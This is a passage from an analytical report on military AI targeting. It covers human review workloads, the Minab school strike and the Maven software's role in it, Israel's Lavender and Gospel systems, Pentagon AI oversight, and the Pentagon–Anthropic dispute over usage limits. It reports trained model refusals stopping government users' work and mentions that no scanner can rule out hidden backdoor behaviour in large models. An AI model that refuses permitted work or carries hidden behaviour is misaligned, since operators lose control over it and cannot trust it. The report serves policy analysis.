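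| What does the system log? | The recommendation, data version, screen contents, review time and any warning that someone dismissed | Give investigators 20 past decisions to reconstruct from the logs alone |
| Who answers for errors? | A named person for the strike decision, another for the age of the data, and another for the software version | Plant an error of each kind and see whether staff can name the right person within an hour |

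The test of refusals matters most because it measures whether the human check works. If operators catch all 29 planted errors, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors. The test must also include plenty of sound recommendations, or an operator could pass by refusing everything.

Supervisors can use logs to detect failing human review after the system enters service. Suppose an officer approves 600 recommendations in a row, spending 15 seconds on each. All 600 may have been right, but the log gives a supervisor reason to insert some wrong ones and see whether the officer catches them.

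### One target every 86 seconds

Kane and Chaudhry put the number of targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign at roughly 1,000. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* gives a similar figure for strikes. Either figure averages about one every 86 seconds.

At 30 minutes each, 1,000 reviews a day take 500 hours of work. That requires 63 people on eight-hour shifts, with about 21 working at any time. If two people must check each target independently, the work requires 125 people.

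Targets do not arrive evenly either. If 400 of the 1,000 need a decision in the first four hours, 50 reviewers must work at the same time. A 20-person cell like the one Probasco describes would have about seven people on duty in each of three shifts. Averaged over all 1,000 targets, they would have just under ten minutes for each, even if they did nothing but review targets.

These staffing figures are small for a force that can send hundreds of aircraft. It is harder to provide reviewers who know the region, can read the imagery and have the authority to refuse, and a force can't recruit them in the week before a war.

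Planners had probably reviewed many of the targets in advance, so the 86-second average does not show that anyone spent only 86 seconds on a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that US Central Command had compiled over decades, with scrutiny by lawyers and another human check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The time since somebody last verified each target would be a more useful figure, but the Pentagon has not published it.

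Some decisions can't wait 30 minutes. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and few people object to fast automatic defences against objects with no people aboard. The law sets no minimum review time, so a force has to choose one for each kind of target. It can allow the most time for targets that will stay in place, such as buildings.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

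More time helps only if people use it to question the recommendation. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues studied students doing a simulated flight task, some of whom had an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students using it followed the advice.

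In 2024, Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military one. Participants briefly saw pictures, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. Although the robot's opinions were random, participants changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

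People can also trust a good aid too little. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people used a detection aid to search photographs for camouflaged soldiers. Most later preferred to rely on their own answers, even after learning that the aid made fewer mistakes. An officer who relies on their own judgment over a good civilian-detection tool could kill civilians it had detected.

People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they trust it. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A one-hour training course could therefore make over-trust worse.

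None of these experiments used trained targeting staff in a real headquarters, and the participants knew that nobody would die. Professionals may do better, or they may do worse because of fatigue and pressure from superiors. Armed forces could find out cheaply by repeating the experiments with their own officers during existing exercises.

The share of errors that human reviewers catch can make a large difference to outcomes. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, five get through when reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and 35 get through when they catch 30%. In both cases, a commander could truthfully tell a parliament that a human approved every strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control when AI shortens the time to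 intervene.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

The most detailed account of the cause of the strike comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of that account by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Satellite pictures from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard, but the targeting record was still about ten years old.

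Shortly before the war and in its first weeks, senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers for targets. Analysts updated the most urgent ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and did not get to many of the others. Both US target databases displayed warnings that staff had to update the information on Iran before using it. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Two sources told Cohen that bypassing them contributed directly to the strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

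The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but its findings never reached the database. This claim also comes from CNN's sources, so the three reports are not independent evidence. The account is still consistent with the satellite pictures, which anyone can check.

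Reports disagree about the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts who had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI was involved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A later Bloomberg investigation, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), described a larger role for Maven. It reported that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. People involved in the internal review said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg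 linked this to staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

These accounts can be reconciled. The original error was probably an outdated record that predated Maven's processing. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software then put that record on a list that looked current and well checked. To prevent this, the system needed to keep the date of the evidence attached to the target and stop the process if the evidence was too old.

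A warning that staff can dismiss is a weak safeguard when their superiors want more targets. A stronger version of Kamien's recheck date would keep any expired record off the strike list until someone verified it. A senior officer could override the block only for one target at a time and under their own name, so that they accepted the risk openly and investigators knew whom to question.

The legal findings are also in dispute. In September, AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the UN mission had found that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile but is consistent with an outdated target record. AP quotes the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding also covered a second strike. EconoTimes quotes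 a different crime for Minab, that of making a civilian object the target of an attack. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

Legally, much depends on whether commanders did everything feasible to verify the target. The ignored warnings are strong evidence that they could have done more. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires taking the strike seriously to learn from it and prevent the next failure.

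So far the Pentagon has made learning difficult. Staff completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. By early July, leaders had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, but another source said both could have happened at once. The investigator submitted findings in April, but Central Command restricted access to the interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a publication date.

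### Lavender and Gospel

In its campaign in Gaza, Israel used systems that more directly recommended whom and what to attack. Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how closely their data resembles that of known militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI in the war.

The officers said Lavender at one stage identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, yet officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Two of them said commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant.

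If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, 3,700 people on it were marked wrongly. Nearly all of them would be men, so confirming that a target is male does almost nothing to find them. The check took a few seconds and led to a human approval, but it didn't test whether the target had been marked correctly.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target under international law. The accounts come from anonymous officers, and no outsider has audited the system or its logs. But the officers' descriptions were specific, and a written rule doesn't show what analysts did in practice.

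Commanders decide how many civilian deaths to accept, and a perfect AI system would still apply that limit, only faster. Research on accuracy alone therefore can't make a targeting process lawful. A review has to examine that limit and the other thresholds commanders set, such as how certain they must be of a target.

### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

Many officers believe that AI can make war less deadly for civilians. People get tired, miss small changes in pictures and can't read every document about a site. Lewis and Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, argued in 2022 that AI could help address two common causes of civilian harm: mistaking civilians for fighters and failing to notice that civilians are present.

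The Minab strike supports part of this argument. Albergotti points out that a closer look at the satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have prevented it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian sites. An AI cross-check flags nine of them, along with 5% of the genuine military targets, for about 59 flags in all. Reviewing these at 30 minutes each takes about 30 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. This is a good use of AI. The remaining risk is that reviewers become less careful with the other 941 targets, one of which is still a civilian site.

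The usual objection is that AI may lead a force to make more strikes, and so more errors, even if its error rate falls. If a force makes 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong place, it makes four errors. If AI cuts the rate to 1% but lets the force make 1,000 strikes, it makes ten. Supporters can reply that faster strikes may end a war sooner, or that careful strikes may replace heavier bombing. Both are possible, so anyone who claims that AI reduces civilian harm should report total harm as well as the error rate, and explain what the force would have done without AI.

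Accuracy in the field is also uneven. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian source quoted by Military Times, says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. Ukraine has strong reasons to automate, since jamming often cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so this reluctance deserves some weight.

The claim that AI reduces civilian harm should be tested. A force could run a cross-check over old target lists, now that it knows what each target really was, and count how many schools and clinics the check would have caught. Civilian-harm specialists would have to help set up the test, which isn't possible if the force has cut their posts.

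### How far practice matches principle

The Pentagon's Responsible AI approach grew out of the 2020 principles. A May 2021 memo set six priorities, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 lines of effort. In January 2026 Hegseth changed the emphasis. According to GAO, Responsible AI now means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and "objectivity" is a main criterion for buying them.

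Neither change helps an officer verify a target. GAO still describes Responsible AI as the way the department implements its 2020 principles, so those principles remain alongside the new definition. But Hegseth also told the department's AI office to align existing AI policy with the new strategy, which could weaken older safeguards without a formal repeal.

By April 2026 the department's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan as incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts and was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring. One of the ten posts was meant for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

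The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because its members were busy with a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter, so it could easily lapse again.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each:

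- Four said that no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
- Four had not identified any operational risks.

The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the targeting work happens. The Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Ten cases can't represent a department with at least 378, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's changes. But the first answer is worrying even in a small sample, because testers can't check whether a system follows a principle if nobody has turned it into a requirement.

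The department agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing. There is reason for caution, because GAO's earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce was still open in May 2026. In 2024 the department planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but wanted more money to do it.

Directive 3000.09 is a stronger tool because it can block a weapon's development or fielding. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, and it does not ban autonomous weapons. It also does not cover software that only recommends targets. People had approved the target of the missile at Minab, so the directive's special review would not have applied.

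The Pentagon was due to revise the directive in September 2026, so anyone copying its wording into a contract should first check which version is in force. The definition of an autonomous weapon is an obvious candidate for revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means but wants the existing definitions updated rather than replaced. A revision could close a bigger gap by requiring similar approval for targeting software above a certain speed or scale.

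### Who wants binding rules

Some members of Congress want a law partly because a defence secretary can easily change a directive. The Senate committee's text would write the directive's review process into statute. It would require the Pentagon's testing office, which has lost many of its staff, to ensure that covered systems work against opponents who adapt. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The text would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

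The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from a Democratic bill. It also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them. Congress was still working on the bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The incident repository may have the best chance of surviving, since the House committee's draft includes a similar programme.

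The case for a treaty is that national policies differ and can change quickly. Many states support the Red Cross's call for bans and restrictions. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. Britain has long argued that existing law is enough if states apply it properly. China has supported a ban in principle, but only on weapons that are fully autonomous and impossible to stop, a definition so narrow that hardly any real system would meet it.

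Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, but states have other reasons to follow its rules. Officers trained under a binding rule are more likely to refuse an order that breaks it, and allies can write the rule into their contracts.

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

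The best-documented concerns about military AI so far involve systems used in Gaza and Iran, where software recommended targets and people approved them. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover these systems. For them, requirements on how recent the data must be, how long people must spend on review and what records they must keep would do more to protect civilians than a ban on full autonomy. A country can adopt these requirements without waiting for an international agreement in Geneva.

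## Who sets limits on use: armed forces and AI suppliers

A government can write its own rules for targeting software, but the company that makes the model may also restrict its use. The most capable models are commercial products with usage policies that state what customers may and may not do with them.

How much control a supplier keeps depends largely on where the model runs. The supplier can replace the model at short notice or close the account if the model runs on the supplier's servers, but not if the force holds a copy on its own secure network. Even then, the supplier can limit use through the contract and by training the model to refuse certain tasks.

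### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 these limits led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later got their own version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

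The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. The clause lets the department use a product for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's policy. Officials had 180 days to arrange this, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, and that period ended in early July.

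Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a "supply chain risk", a status meant for suppliers that might endanger national security by allowing sabotage, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

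Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
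- 3 March: Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- 4 March: Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- 5 March: the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.
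- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her.
- 8 April: the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law.
- 1 May: the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

US forces kept using Claude in the Iran campaign, which began the day after Trump's order, as the phase-out period allowed. This suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend heavily on one model.

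### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and called the broad measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company without due process for criticising it in public. The Pentagon remained free to buy from other suppliers.

The evidence Lin examined also showed that, after delivering a model, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down the deployed copy. To update Claude, the company has to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

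The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the label by two votes to one under a 2018 supply-chain law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

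The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied different laws and gave weight to different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic had no remote switch, but trained refusals and contract disputes can still interrupt work.

Government lawyers also argued that models are too large and opaque to check like hardware. The TrojAI results support this argument, since no scanner can reliably rule out hidden behaviour in a large language model. But the same problem applies to every supplier's model, including Claude's replacements.

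For now the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

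### The rule against supplier shut-off

In June, Memorandum 11 turned part of the dispute into a general rule. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on.

Even if a contract forbids a supplier from shutting off its model, the supplier can still do so. To remove that ability, an armed force needs its own copy of the model on computers it controls, and has to approve each new version. Requiring approval slows urgent repairs. If a supplier finds that a certain phrase makes its agent leak files, it can fix its own servers within hours, but the copy on a secret network stays vulnerable until officials approve the new version. The contract should therefore name someone who can approve an emergency fix within a day.

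The rule's wording is unclear about whether a model's trained refusals count as blocking use. If they do, most commercial models would break the rule, because they refuse some requests. Buyers and suppliers would do better to agree in the contract which refusals are acceptable.

The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", so a supplier can't tell whether refusing one kind of use would count.

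A less noticed provision gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. This may protect forces better, because a force with a tested alternative has less need to compel a supplier.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president and courts can punish a commander, but Amodei was not elected. Officers also know classified facts that suppliers don't. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A phone call is a poor safeguard in a fast-moving operation, even if the company meant this as a concession. With eight suppliers, an officer might also have to remember eight usage policies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*,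 accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

An "any lawful use" term gives no more protection than the law itself, and the department's own lawyers usually interpret that law first, often in secret. A rule that let an agency read public posts may have been tolerable when the agency had 50 analysts, but under the same rule a model can read millions of posts.

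Suppliers can reply that they know how their models fail. Nobody objects when an aircraft maker states a maximum load, and Amodei similarly presented Anthropic's limits as the result of studying how its models behave. Companies are also normally free to turn down work they think is wrong. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But a supplier that can't see how a force uses its model also can't see what other safeguards are in place, so its limits may be too cautious or too loose.

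Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rests largely on a claim about how reliable the models are, which tests could settle. The company and the department could agree on the test conditions and an acceptable error rate, and lift the limit for any model that passes. Testing can't settle whether to keep Anthropic's limit on surveillance, because that limit is mainly about what the law ought to allow.

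A legislature can set limits on how armed forces use AI. A statute would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and no company would have to police its own customer. The Senate committee's draft defence act already takes this approach to nuclear launch decisions. But Congress is slow, and detailed technical rules go out of date quickly, so a law might set out what a system must be shown to do and leave the thresholds to regulators. After Trump signed Memorandum 11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

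US allies have less influence over these limits. A British force that uses an American model depends on the policies of both the supplier and the US government, neither of which Parliament controls. In China, where companies must cooperate with state security bodies on request, a supplier would find it hard to refuse openly.

### Keeping a record of limits

Whoever sets the limits, a force has to know where each one lies, or it may lose some of them when it changes models.

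| Where the limit lies | Example | Who can change it | How staff find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model refuses to write code for a cyberattack | The supplier, by training a new version | The model declines or gives a vague answer |
| Software around the model | A filter blocks questions about explosives | Whoever runs the filter | They see an error message |
| The supplier's usage policy | No lethal autonomous warfare | Both sides, by changing the contract | They read the contract |
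| Military policy | A named officer must approve each strike on a building | The force | Orders and training |
| Law | No attacks aimed at civilians | Legislatures and treaty parties | Legal advice |

A replacement model may refuse work that the old one did. If it refuses one step in 200, and refusals are independent, it will stop during about 22% of 50-step tasks. It may also do things that the old model refused. If the old model would not compile files on named citizens, and staff relied on this without writing the ban into their own software, switching to a model that will compile them removes the safeguard.

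Researchers could build a standard set of permitted and forbidden requests, run it on both models and list every difference. Before the switch, engineers would then build the limits the force wants to keep into the force's own software.

### Replacing a model

A modular open architecture lets engineers replace one model with another, but it doesn't make the two behave alike. Staff may have spent months refining instructions for the old model, and the new one may use tools differently or handle long documents less well. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products for the government because some contained work done with Claude's help.

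More than a month after the Pentagon had cleared eight suppliers, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ended on 1 September. Ten days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. The switch therefore took about seven months, even with a presidential order behind it. The lawsuits may have affected the pace, so this figure is not a reliable standard for other armed forces.

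Much of the work is retesting. Suppose a force uses a model for 40 jobs and runs the 299-question test for a failure rate below 1% for each one. At ten minutes a question, the tests take about 2,000 hours, or a month's work for 12 people. Testing only the five jobs an operation can't do without takes about 250 hours. A force could keep a second model tested for those five and test it for the other 35 only when needed.

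If the chance of losing a supplier in any year is 5%, a force with one supplier has a 23% chance of losing it within five years. If it has two suppliers and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year within five years is about 1%. The risks are not independent if both models run in the same company's data centre, or if both suppliers object to the same use.

A force also needs a backup during the switch. The contract could give it the right to keep running the last approved copy for a year after a dispute. A smaller open model on the force's own computers could handle simple jobs, and staff could do the most urgent work by hand. To test whether these measures are enough, exercise organisers could turn off the main model without warning, then measure how long staff take to resume work and how many of their plans are still sound.

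### The "decision sovereignty" proposal

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer a general design for avoiding dependence on a supplier. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model gets which task
- when a model is updated, replaced or restored to an earlier version
- what the system refuses to do or refers to a senior officer
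- what the system logs
- who gives final approval

They warn of a sudden shut-off, and also that an update can change the errors a model makes, that a force may be unable to find out why a model refused a task, and that staff may gradually adapt their own standards to one product's limits.

In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only do analysis. State-owned software sends them tasks, converts their answers into a common format, checks them against the force's rules and passes them to a person. Wei and Shu also propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This question is the most useful part of the proposal because a force can put it in a contract and test it in an exercise.

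The design is untested. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no prototype or trial. They also keep the workings of their "Energetic Paradigm" secret, so other engineers can't check the design. Shu's institute is named after the paradigm, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

Software around a model can add limits, but it can't reliably remove a refusal trained into the model. It can only send the task to another model, which doesn't help if they all refuse. A common format ensures that the next program can read the replacement model's answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is as good as the old model's. If a contractor writes the state's software, as Palantir does for Maven, the force may come to depend on that contractor.

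A small trial would show whether the design is worth building. Engineers could build the same planning assistant twice, connecting it to a model once directly and once through a state-owned layer. They could then replace the model in both versions and compare the hours of rework and the loss of accuracy.
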